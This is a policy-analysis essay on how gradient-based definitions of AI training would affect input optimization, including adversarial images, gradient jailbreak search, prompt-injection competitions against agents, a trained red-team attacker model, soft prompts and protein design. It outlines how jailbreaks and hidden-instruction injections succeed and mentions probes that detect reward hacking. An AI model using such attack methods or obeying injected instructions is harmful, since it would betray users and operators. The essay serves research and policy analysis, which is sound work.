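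- **Transluce.** Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Assessors could do much of this by reading transcripts and running the models forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Limited access may currently restrict gradient-based audits more than any law would.

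Goodfire is the most relevant of the four because it specializes in interpretability. OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026 while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. In September, the nonprofit research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's published training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test fixes. Such work is close to training-data attribution, where gradients are hardest to replace, and testing a fix can involve training the model again.

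But Goodfire has also developed a method that can run without gradients. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, can detect reward hacking as it happens. A trained probe needs only the activations from an ordinary forward pass, so developers could keep using existing probes under a ban on backward passes. They could also fit simple new ones by methods such as least squares, which don't require a backward pass through the model or the probe.

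## How adversarial prompt search and other input optimization use gradients

Attribution explains how a model responded to an input that somebody had already chosen. Input optimization uses the same activation gradients to produce a new input. The researcher freezes the weights, picks a target score, such as the probability of a particular answer, and repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the model forward to compute the score.
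2. Run a backward pass to find how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input.
3. Change the input to improve the score.

The two-weight network went through this cycle when its input moved from 2 towards 3.33 while both weights stayed fixed. Researchers apply the same cycle to photographs, prompts and protein sequences. Backward passes account for about half of the computation in some of this work and a fraction of a percent in other cases. Methods without gradients can replace the cycle much better for some purposes than for others.

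### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method makes one in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss for the correct label and ε is a small number. Every pixel value goes up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

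Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, the typical gradient is 0.001 and ε is 0.01. Each change then raises the loss by about 0.00001, and together they raise it by about 1.5, provided the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance.

The loss isn't exactly linear, so a stronger attack takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from its original value, the software sets it back to that limit. This method, projected gradient descent, divides its computation about evenly between forward and backward passes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that such simple algorithms, which need little computation, break defences of image classifiers far more effectively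 than any human could.

A ban on backward passes would therefore take away the best tool for testing image classifiers. A researcher could still estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time, but each step would take about 150,000 forward passes instead of one forward and one backward pass. Random sampling would need fewer passes but give a rougher estimate.

The ban would also affect adversarial training, the main defence. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimizes the altered images inside the training loop. If the software takes ten attack steps for each training step, the attack takes about as much computation as 20 forward passes, and the training step about as much as three. About 87% of the computation then goes into changing images while the weights are fixed. A parameter-update test that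 covers work contributing to an update would count all of this computation, because each update depends on the altered images.

### Feature visualization

Researchers also optimize images to find out what a network has learned. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen part of an image classifier responds strongly. The target can be a single neuron, a whole layer, a class such as "dog", or a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image.

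Searching a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most is simpler, but optimization can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear with it in photographs. One neuron's optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

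Optimization alone usually produces a picture full of fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but looks like nothing in particular. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns to adversarial images, since both exploit responses that natural pictures never trigger. Part of the cause is the way many networks shrink an image between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To get a recognizable picture, researchers add a constraint, known as regularization. The article describes three families:

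- Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step. This removes noise, but also removes genuine edges.
- Shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain.
- Using a second network, trained on real pictures, to keep the image realistic.

The third gives the most lifelike results, but a viewer can't easily tell which details came from the network under study and which came from the network that made the picture realistic.

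Researchers later built networks whose visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how those networks handled ordinary photographs. They also found evidence that unaltered networks process the optimized images very differently from photographs. A visualization can therefore suggest what a neuron does, but researchers need to check it against photographs.

That check requires only forward passes. Under a ban on backward passes, researchers could still look for the photographs that activate each neuron, and one run through a large collection would cover every neuron. They could no longer generate a picture to test a hypothesis, such as that a neuron responds to dog heads. This would be a smaller loss than that of gradient attacks on image classifiers, which have no comparable substitute.

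### Why text is harder than images

Gradients are harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. A language model converts each token into a vector, and the gradient gives a direction in which changing that vector would improve the score. Most vectors in that direction don't correspond to any token. A soft prompt avoids this problem by using the vectors directly, without converting them back into words, but producing a text prompt requires replacing one token with another.

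The jumps are often too large for the gradient to predict well. Suppose tokens have vectors (a, b) and the loss is (a − 2)² + (b − 0.5)². The current token is at (1, 0), where the loss is 1.25 and the gradient is (−2, −1). Two replacements are available:

| Replacement | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | −3 | +6 |

The gradient's linear estimate favours the second token, but that token makes the loss much worse. A text search therefore uses the gradient to list promising replacements, then tests them with forward passes. Attribution patching uses the same linear estimate and can fail for the same reason.

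The best-known method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced to find text that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Each step works as follows:

1. One forward and one backward pass estimate the effect of every possible single-token replacement.
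2. The software picks 512 replacements at random from the most promising ones.
3. It runs a forward pass for each of the 512 altered prompts and keeps the best.

The gradient greatly reduces the number of replacements the software has to test. With 20 replaceable positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, testing all of them would take 600,000 forward passes per step. How the software chooses from the list also affects the success rate. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, considered only one position per step. With the same number of forward evaluations, AutoPrompt made a 7-billion-parameter model produce an exact forbidden text in 25% of cases, while the newer method succeeded in 88%.

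### Counting the operations

Each step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so a full search takes 256,500 forward passes and 500 backward passes. They described the forward evaluations as "by far the dominant computation". Nasr and colleagues give the same settings, 500 steps with 512 queries each.

The compute depends on the length of the prompt. In experiments by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, the average was between 80 and 120 tokens. With 100 tokens and 7 billion parameters, one forward pass takes 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, and a backward pass with frozen weights takes about the same. The whole search then comes to:

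500 × 514 × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its rated speed would take about 12 minutes. The backward passes make up 0.2% of the computation and would take less than two seconds of that time. Ehghaghi and colleagues more cautiously count the gradient step as three forward passes to allow for overheads, but that raises the share only to 0.6%.

More recent work uses similar amounts of compute. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new search algorithms, allowed 10¹⁷ FLOP per search on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 10¹⁸ on a model with 70 billion.

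A gradient-occurrence test would classify a job by a fraction of a percent of its computation, because over 99% of the job is forward computation. The practical effect depends on how much of the job counts towards the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in the MIRI drafts. A lab could run about 28,000 searches on the 7-billion-parameter model before it had to report anything if the whole job counts, or about 14 million if only the backward passes count. A drafter who chose this test would have to specify which computation counts.

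The backward passes also don't have to run on the model the lab wants to test. Zou and colleagues optimized their text on small open-weight models and then tried it on commercial models whose weights they couldn't access. The commercial models ran only forward passes. Between 2% and 88% of the harmful requests succeeded, depending on the model. But optimized text doesn't transfer reliably between models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved it from one open model to another in 2026, it succeeded in only 15% of cases.

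### Red-teaming without gradients

A red team has several other ways to search for harmful prompts. Nasr and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers:

- gradient-guided search
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to propose prompts that work
- evolutionary search, in which an unchanged language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts
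- a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes

The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. They used gradient-guided search on only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. One comparison is too little evidence to rank the two methods, but the researchers recommend the other three approaches because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable.

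The defence in that comparison was a protective prompt that its developers had also optimized with gradients, so a ban on backward passes would have prevented it as well as both attacks.

Human testers as a group did better than evolutionary search in the 29 scenarios where the two could be compared. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario independently and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

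Neither group needed gradients, and gradient-free attacks also tend to use less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation each of three attacks needed, on average, to reach a 50% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Attack | Compute to 50% success (trillion FLOP) | Success rate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 400 | 73% |
| Prompts rewritten by a language model | 39 | 97% |
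| Fixed templates | 23 | 94% |

The experiment ran gradient search for only ten steps with 128 candidates per step, far below the published settings, so its results are weak evidence of what a full search could achieve. The gap also depends on model size. The gradient method needed about 2.4 times as much compute as the templates on a model with half a billion parameters, and 18 times as much on one with 7 billion. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, tested four types of attack on several model families and similarly found that prompting attacks were generally the most compute-efficient. These attacks were also among the hardest to notice.

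Testing without gradients already happens on a large scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material such as emails and documents. They made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once.

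Automated methods can also do without gradients. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had an AI agent write and revise whole attack programs instead of individual prompts. On models that the agent had not used during development, the programs' average success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative. Users don't need to fine-tune a model, access its weights or have their own AI chips.

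### Red-teaming by a trained attacker

The largest published red-teaming effort takes the opposite approach and trains a model to attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an OpenAI model that learned by playing against a varied group of defending models:

1. The attacker receives a task, such as getting an agent to reveal private data, and a place to hide its instructions, such as a search result.
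2. It tries out attacks on the defender, studies the responses and submits its best attempt.
3. Software checks that the attack is valid and whether it worked.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker to favour successful attacks. It also updates the defenders, which earn rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks.

The attacker uses the defender's behavior and sometimes the probability of each token, but never the defender's gradients. Wallace and colleagues describe gradient-guided search as a distinct and complementary approach. They note that it often requires access to the weights and that its results don't transfer easily to new models.

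According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of cases in scenarios based on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, compared with 13% for human testers. The human figure is far below the 100% that Nasr and colleagues found, but the studies used different models and tasks, and Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

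OpenAI used about as much compute on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. Every version of the legal definition would treat this as training, since it updates the weights of both the attacker and the defenders. Under the EU guidelines it also wouldn't be purely diagnostic, because the attacks were used in developing GPT-5.6, although OpenAI might be able to exclude it as auxiliary model training. Once trained, the attacker needs only forward passes. Under a ban on backward passes, a company that already had a trained attacker could keep using it, but couldn't update it as the models it tested improved.

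The table shows how the two computational tests would classify each approach, assuming that nobody trains on the prompts it finds.

| Approach | Gradient-occurrence test | Parameter-update test |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers and fixed templates | Not training | Not training |
| Prompts or programs written by an unchanged model | Not training | Not training |
| Gradient-guided search | Training | Not training |
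| Training an attacker | Training | Training |
| Using a trained attacker | Not training | Not training |

### What gradient search still adds

Most red-teaming of language models could therefore continue without gradients, but some weaknesses would become harder to find. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025), human testers often miss strange-looking, very effective inputs that gradient search finds.

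Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had received extra safety training. After the training, the success rate of rewritten prompts fell from 98% to 75% and that of templates fell from 86% to 83%, but the success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who used only the first two methods would have wrongly concluded that the new version was safer in every respect. The finding comes from a single pair of models and a short search, so it doesn't show that safety training usually has this effect.

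Gradient search may also improve. The AI agents in *Claudini* produced algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. They did this mostly by combining parts of earlier algorithms and tuning their settings. The comparisons that favour prompting used older algorithms, so they may understate what gradients can now contribute. The agents' algorithms also worked on models that were not used to develop them, though they still need gradient access to each model they attack.

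A ban would matter most to developers testing their own models and to anyone studying open-weight ones, because they can run gradient search today.

### Guided image generation

Input optimization also has uses that have nothing to do with safety. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The generator estimates what small change would make the picture more realistic. To steer the result towards a label such as "dog", the software can add the gradient from a separate classifier:

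∇ₓ log p(x | y) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

Here x is the picture and y is the label. The equation follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a picture given a label to the probability of a label given a picture. A forward pass through the generator gives the first term on the right. The second term measures how each pixel affects the probability of the label, so computing it takes a backward pass through the classifier. The procedure changes only the picture and keeps both networks' weights fixed.

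This is closely related to the third kind of regularization in feature visualization. Olah and colleagues point out that a researcher who optimizes an image for both realism and a class label ends up with a generator for that class. The main difference is that the researcher wants to learn about the classifier, while the user of an image generator wants the picture.

Classifier-free guidance, a widely used alternative, lets image generators follow a label or a written description without a classifier. The generator runs forward twice, once with the description and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two results. These generators would still work under a ban on backward passes, but users could not steer a finished generator with their own scoring network unless they retrained the generator or produced many pictures and kept the best.

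### Designing proteins with a frozen model

BindCraft, which its developers published in *Nature* in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. It relies on AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold2 also estimates how confident it is in each prediction. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review, and *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describe the main steps:

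1. The user chooses a target protein and a range of lengths for the new one, and can also choose where it should attach.
2. The software starts with a random sequence, and AlphaFold2 predicts how the two proteins would fit together.
3. A backward pass through AlphaFold2 shows how changes to the sequence would affect its confidence in the fit, and the software adjusts the sequence accordingly.
4. After many rounds, another network redesigns the parts of the new protein that don't touch the target.
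5. The software predicts the shape again with a different version of AlphaFold2 and discards designs that fail its checks.

A protein sequence consists of separate units, like text, but each unit is one of only 20 standard amino acids. The software can treat each position as a mixture of them and gradually settle on one. AlphaFold2 learned from real protein complexes, so its high confidence suggests that a design resembles something that could exist, but researchers still have to make the protein and test it.

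BindCraft's developers reported that between 10% and 100% of their designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, by another group, tested the software on shorter chains called peptides. The researchers used it as published, "without any model retraining or parameter tuning". They found peptides that bound strongly to two of their targets, both involved in cancer. They detected no binding to a third, the PD-1/PD-L1 interface, which helps regulate the immune system.

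Other researchers are already applying the method to medicine. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, a study of engineered receptors for immune cells, used BindCraft to design proteins that attach to a molecule common in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The study also used RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that proposes protein shapes and doesn't normally need backward passes. A ban would therefore leave biologists with an alternative, but the two programs search in different ways, and a team that can run both has more candidates to test.

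BindCraft is a hard case for a gradient-occurrence test because it is far from what the test is meant to control. Its users produce a protein sequence and don't train a model. An exemption for safety research wouldn't help them, since they are looking for drugs. A size threshold would usually protect them, because each run typically uses one chip, and a single H100 at half its rated speed would need almost eight months to reach 10²² FLOP.

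### Models that compute gradients to answer

The economic case for a ban assumes that a finished model needs only forward passes. Energy-based models are an exception. An ordinary language model calculates its prediction directly, while an energy-based model takes a possible prediction and returns a number, the energy, that measures how badly it fits the context. To get an answer, the software starts with a guess and lowers the energy by gradient descent:

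ŷ ← ŷ − α ∇E(x, ŷ)

Here x is the context, ŷ is the current prediction, E is the energy, α is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to ŷ. Suppose the energy for some context is (ŷ − 5)² and the first guess is 3. The energy is 4 and the gradient is −4, so a step with α = 0.25 moves the prediction to 4 and lowers the energy to 1. A second step moves it to 4.5 and lowers the energy to 0.25, and neither step changes the model's parameters.

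*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) applies this idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It presents one version that resembles GPT models, another that can use context from both directions, and training techniques intended to make them work at larger scale. The number of steps can vary, so the software can use more computation on a difficult prediction, which the paper treats as a form of thinking.

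Energy-based models are still a research topic. According to the paper, there was no known public energy-based model on the scale of the large general-purpose models when it was published. If developers adopted them, a gradient-occurrence test would count every answer as training, and a chip that blocked backward passes couldn't run the model in the usual way. The parameter-update test would count the same computation as ordinary use.

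A size threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because a popular service processes so much text. An energy-based model with 70 billion parameters and one gradient step per token would reach 10²² FLOP after about 36 billion tokens. A service processing 480 trillion tokens a month, the rate Google reported in May 2025, would process that many in just over three minutes.

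## Whether an optimized input can replace training

Many of the optimized inputs described so far are used once, for example to fool a classifier on one photograph or to produce one protein. But someone can also optimize an input, store it and attach it to every later request, so that a frozen model performs well on a task it previously did badly. Developers usually get that result by fine-tuning. A parameter-update test could treat fine-tuning and the stored input differently, on the assumption that a model whose weights stay the same hasn't become more capable.

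The two-weight network shows why this assumption is only partly right. With weights of 3 and 0.5, it computes y = 0.5 × 3x, so an input of 2 gives 3. Suppose a stored number v is added to the activation on every run, making the output 0.5 × (3x + v). Gradient descent on v, with both weights frozen, finds v = 4, which gives the desired output of 5. The network now outputs 1.5x + 2 for every input, although its weights haven't changed. But no value of v can change the slope of 1.5, whereas changing either weight would.

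In a large model, v is a steering vector, which software adds to the activations at a chosen layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes an early case in which researchers optimized a separate vector for each sentence until a frozen language model reproduced that sentence. Each vector worked for only one sentence, so a vector that worked for a whole task would be a closer substitute for fine-tuning. Large models also have non-linear layers, so a stored vector can change how they process an input as well as shift the result.

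### Soft prompts and prefixes

The learned vectors of a soft prompt go in front of the vectors for the user's text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for T5, a family of Google language models, as follows:

1. Put 100 adjustable vectors in front of a labelled example.
2. Run the frozen model and compute the loss for the correct answer.
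3. Run a backward pass through the whole model to get gradients for the 100 vectors.
4. Let the optimizer update those vectors and nothing else.

They repeated this for 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each. The procedure is the same as fine-tuning except for what the optimizer changes.

The largest T5 model has 11 billion parameters. Each soft-prompt vector has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 vectors has 409,600 and a prompt of five has 20,480. Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with fine-tuning all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did worse on small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient fine-tuning, gives a similar threshold of about 10 billion for the two methods to become comparable.

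Soft prompts also did far better than written ones. A T5 model with a soft prompt outscored GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger but had only a written prompt with a few examples.

Before obtaining these results, Lester and colleagues gave T5 some ordinary training. It had learned to fill gaps in text, so they trained it to continue text instead, for up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth of its original pre-training. Without this, some mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer. The largest model did well with or without it.

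If each example had 500 tokens, a soft prompt for the largest model would take at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.2% of the reporting threshold in the MIRI drafts.

Prefix tuning adds learned vectors at every layer instead of only the first. Li and Liang used it to make GPT-2 turn tables of facts into sentences, storing about 250,000 numbers per task, 0.1% of the model's size. The results were comparable to full fine-tuning, and better when there were few examples or the topics were new. When another model summarized news articles, the prefix scored 35.05 and fine-tuning scored 37.25 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. A prefix 20 times larger scored 36.05. One pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with a prefix and 0.3 hours with fine-tuning, which matches the two-thirds ratio expected when the weights are frozen.

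### Making a classifier do another job

Lester's soft prompts and Li and Liang's prefixes adapted language models to other language tasks. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein attempted a bigger change in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They took six image classifiers trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object and tried to make them count squares.

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" describes an experiment that made an image classifier count squares. A small picture of one to ten squares was placed in the middle of a larger image, and the pixels around it were optimized to form a single frame that had to work for every picture. Each of the first ten object labels was assigned a number. With the right frame, the classifier output "white shark", the label for three, when the picture contained three squares. The paper also reports similar frames for recognizing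 handwritten digits and for sorting small colour photographs into ten categories.

| Task | Accuracy across the six classifiers |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Recognizing digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Recognizing digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Sorting small photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| Recognizing digits, with random weights in the classifier | 10.3% to 93.3% |

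Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on the digit and photograph tasks. The shuffled digits look like noise, so the classifiers can't have succeeded merely because digits resemble the photographs they were trained on. The frame applied the classifiers' existing computations to a new task.

The last row shows how much the original training mattered. Of the six classifiers with random weights, one reached 93.3% and the others reached at most 45%. Elsayed and colleagues couldn't tell whether no good frame existed for those five or whether gradient descent failed to find one. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) reports that when and why reprogramming works is still largely unknown, although other researchers had by then used image classifiers to classify DNA sequences and text. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reports that reprogramming can beat fine-tuning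 when there is little data.

For the photograph task, the published optimization settings for one classifier amount to 300,000 steps with 300 examples each, or 90 million examples. That is about 70 passes through the 1.3 million photographs in the standard version of ImageNet, the collection used to train the classifiers. Optimizing an input may therefore take as many examples as training a model, though each example takes less compute.

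### A trained memory for a document

When a language model reads a text, it stores two vectors per token at each layer, called keys and values, so that it can refer back without reading the text again. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters it takes 84 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, according to Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*. They trained a much smaller cache, which they call a Cartridge, to do the same job:

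1. Copy the ordinary cache for the first part of the document as a starting point.
2. Have the model write questions and answers about passages from the document.
3. Run the frozen model on these conversations with the relevant passage in view, and again with the trainable cache instead.
4. Adjust the cache by gradient descent until the two runs predict similar next tokens.

On long medical records, research papers and a language textbook, Cartridges gave answers of the same quality as putting the whole document in the prompt. The method used 38.6 times less memory on average and let a server produce text up to 26.4 times faster.

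The textbook teaches Kalamang, a language with few written sources, and at 484,000 tokens it is too long for the 8-billion-parameter model in the experiment to read in one prompt. The model's translations scored 11 points higher with a Cartridge trained on the whole book than when it read only the first 130,000 tokens, so in practice it had learned something from a text it could not read whole. But it did about equally well without the Cartridge when it read a 60,000-token version that people had edited for the task. The Cartridge therefore supplied information that the model already had the ability to use.

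Training one Cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips. If the chips ran at half their rated speed, that is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a company could make roughly 1,400 Cartridges before the total reached the reporting threshold. Cartridges are more like installed software than the result of an experiment, because users can load one repeatedly and can load two trained separately to answer questions that need both documents.

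### Optimizing hidden states during an answer

LatentSeek, a method from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, stores nothing between questions. It optimizes the model's hidden states, the vectors from which the output layer chooses each token, while the model works on a single problem:

1. The model writes an ordinary answer, and the software keeps the hidden states for an opening portion of it, such as the first 20%.
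2. The model scores its own answer between −1 and 0.
3. If the score is too low, a gradient step changes the hidden states to make the rejected opening less likely.
4. The model writes a new answer from the changed opening, and the cycle repeats, usually up to ten times.

The experiments used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised average accuracy from 67% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 80%. Writing several answers and choosing the best gave 71%. On a harder set, MATH-500, the method raised accuracy from 53% to 58%. On a competition with 30 problems, it solved about two more problems on average. It typically needed one or two updates per problem.

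The paper also compares LatentSeek with methods that train the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, LatentSeek scored 83.7% on GSM8K, while the best trained alternative scored 79.2%. But a written prompt with a few worked examples scored 83.4% without any gradients, so the GSM8K result is weak evidence that optimizing hidden states can replace training. LatentSeek beat that prompt by more on MATH-500, 54.6% to 42.5%.

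Most of the benefit came from the model's ability to recognize a bad answer. Replacing the model's scores with a constant −1 lowered average accuracy in one GSM8K setting from 77% to 63%, close to the 62% for ordinary reasoning. When a judge with the answer key provided the scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 82.8% on MATH-500, averaging 62 updates per problem. This shows that the model could produce the correct answers, but not that it could have identified them without the key.

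LatentSeek also raises a difficulty for the gradient-occurrence test. Its gradient passes only through the output layer. If that layer is linear, the gradient of a token's log-probability is that token's row of weights minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. A programmer could calculate this with ordinary arithmetic, without calling a backward function.

### Whether an input can teach a new skill

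Most of these results fit the view that an optimized input draws out abilities the model already has. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give a mathematical reason. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens in view. Suppose it gives 0.6 to one word and 0.2 to another. If a prefix attracts half of the attention, those shares fall to 0.3 and 0.1, but the first word still gets three times as much as the second. For a prefix that attracts a share α of the attention, the effect on the head is:

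new output = (1 − α) × original output + α × contribution from the prefix

The prefix can reduce the text's contribution to the attention head's output and add its own, but it can't change how much attention the head gives each word of the text relative to the others. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine which words attract attention. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine existing skills, but can't teach a task that needs a new pattern of attention. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters can be enough to learn such a task.

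This argument holds exactly only when a layer's inputs are fixed. A prefix in an early layer changes what later layers receive, so it can change their attention indirectly. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes can alter a language model's attention patterns significantly and still perform badly. The limit on performance seems real, but fixed attention may not be its main cause.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar limit in a simple setting where the best possible answer can be calculated. The researchers trained small networks to predict coin flips, using a new, randomly biased coin for each sequence. Such a network learns to estimate the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). They then tried to adapt it to two new tasks.

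The first task always used a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the network's predictions essentially perfect. It did better than any sequence of six real flips, because the vectors could put the network into states that no real flips would produce.

The other task used one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, picked at random for each sequence. The ideal prediction for heads starts at 50%, rises to 68% after one head and levels off near 80% after many. Without a prompt, the network's learned rule would give 67% after one head, which is close to ideal, but overshoot to 92% after ten heads. A prompt of three heads and three tails would lower these predictions to 56% and 78%, making the first too low and the second close to correct. More flips in the prompt make the network change its estimate more slowly, but they can't restrict it to the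 two possible coins.

A soft prompt isn't bound by this rule, and it helped, but it never reached the ideal predictions, even when lengthened from 6 to 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached them, as did LoRA on the transformer. The experiment is tiny, but it isolates a case where a frozen model was trained on all the relevant data and still can't be prompted into the right behaviour.

There is also theoretical evidence that an optimized input can replace training. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews a proof that suitable prefixes can make a frozen transformer approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that even a single untrained attention layer with random weights can approximate a wide class of smooth functions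 if it gets the right soft prompt.

The soft prompts make the layer imitate a classical statistical method, which predicts a value by averaging known examples and giving the closest ones the most weight. The prompt serves the function that trained weights normally would. For an accurate result, the prompt must grow longer or contain larger numbers. This kind of averaging also needs far more examples as the number of relevant dimensions rises, and predicting text involves a great many dimensions.

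Experiments on untrained networks are less encouraging than the proofs. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt made a small untrained transformer predict coin flips quite well, but its predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than 50 flips, the length used for tuning. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prefix on a randomly initialized GPT-2 did barely better than always giving the most common answer. In practice, an optimized input is useful only with a model that someone has already trained.

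### How LoRA differs

LoRA also freezes the original weights, but its added matrices change how each layer processes an input. In the two-weight network, LoRA would add a learned number to w₁, which changes the slope. In a transformer, it can change which words receive attention, so the limit Petrov and colleagues describe doesn't apply.

The number of stored values doesn't distinguish optimized inputs from trained weights. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 131,072 numbers, less than a third as many as Lester and colleagues' default soft prompt for the largest T5. A 0.96-gigabyte Cartridge holds nearly half a billion numbers if each takes 16 bits.

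Cartridges sometimes adapt a model better than LoRA does. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained both on the same material. At about 0.6 gigabytes, the Cartridge scored 4.5 points higher than LoRA on Kalamang translation. Large LoRA adapters also damaged the model's general knowledge. As the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a Cartridge nearly the same size as the largest adapter, it fell only to 54.3%. Cartridges, which count as inputs under one reading of the law, therefore worked better for adding a document's contents than LoRA, which clearly adds parameters.

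A developer can also merge a finished LoRA adapter into the original weights by adding the matrices together. The deployed model then no longer stores the frozen weights separately. A rule that applied only when the original weights changed would not cover the adapter until the developer merged it, even though the model gives essentially the same answers before and after.

### Input or parameter

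The MIRI draft treaty defines training in terms of parameters, which it describes as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", such as weights and biases. A soft prompt arguably falls under the treaty's exclusion for prompting, because it enters the model in the same place as a written prompt, and every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt made of its tokens' vectors.

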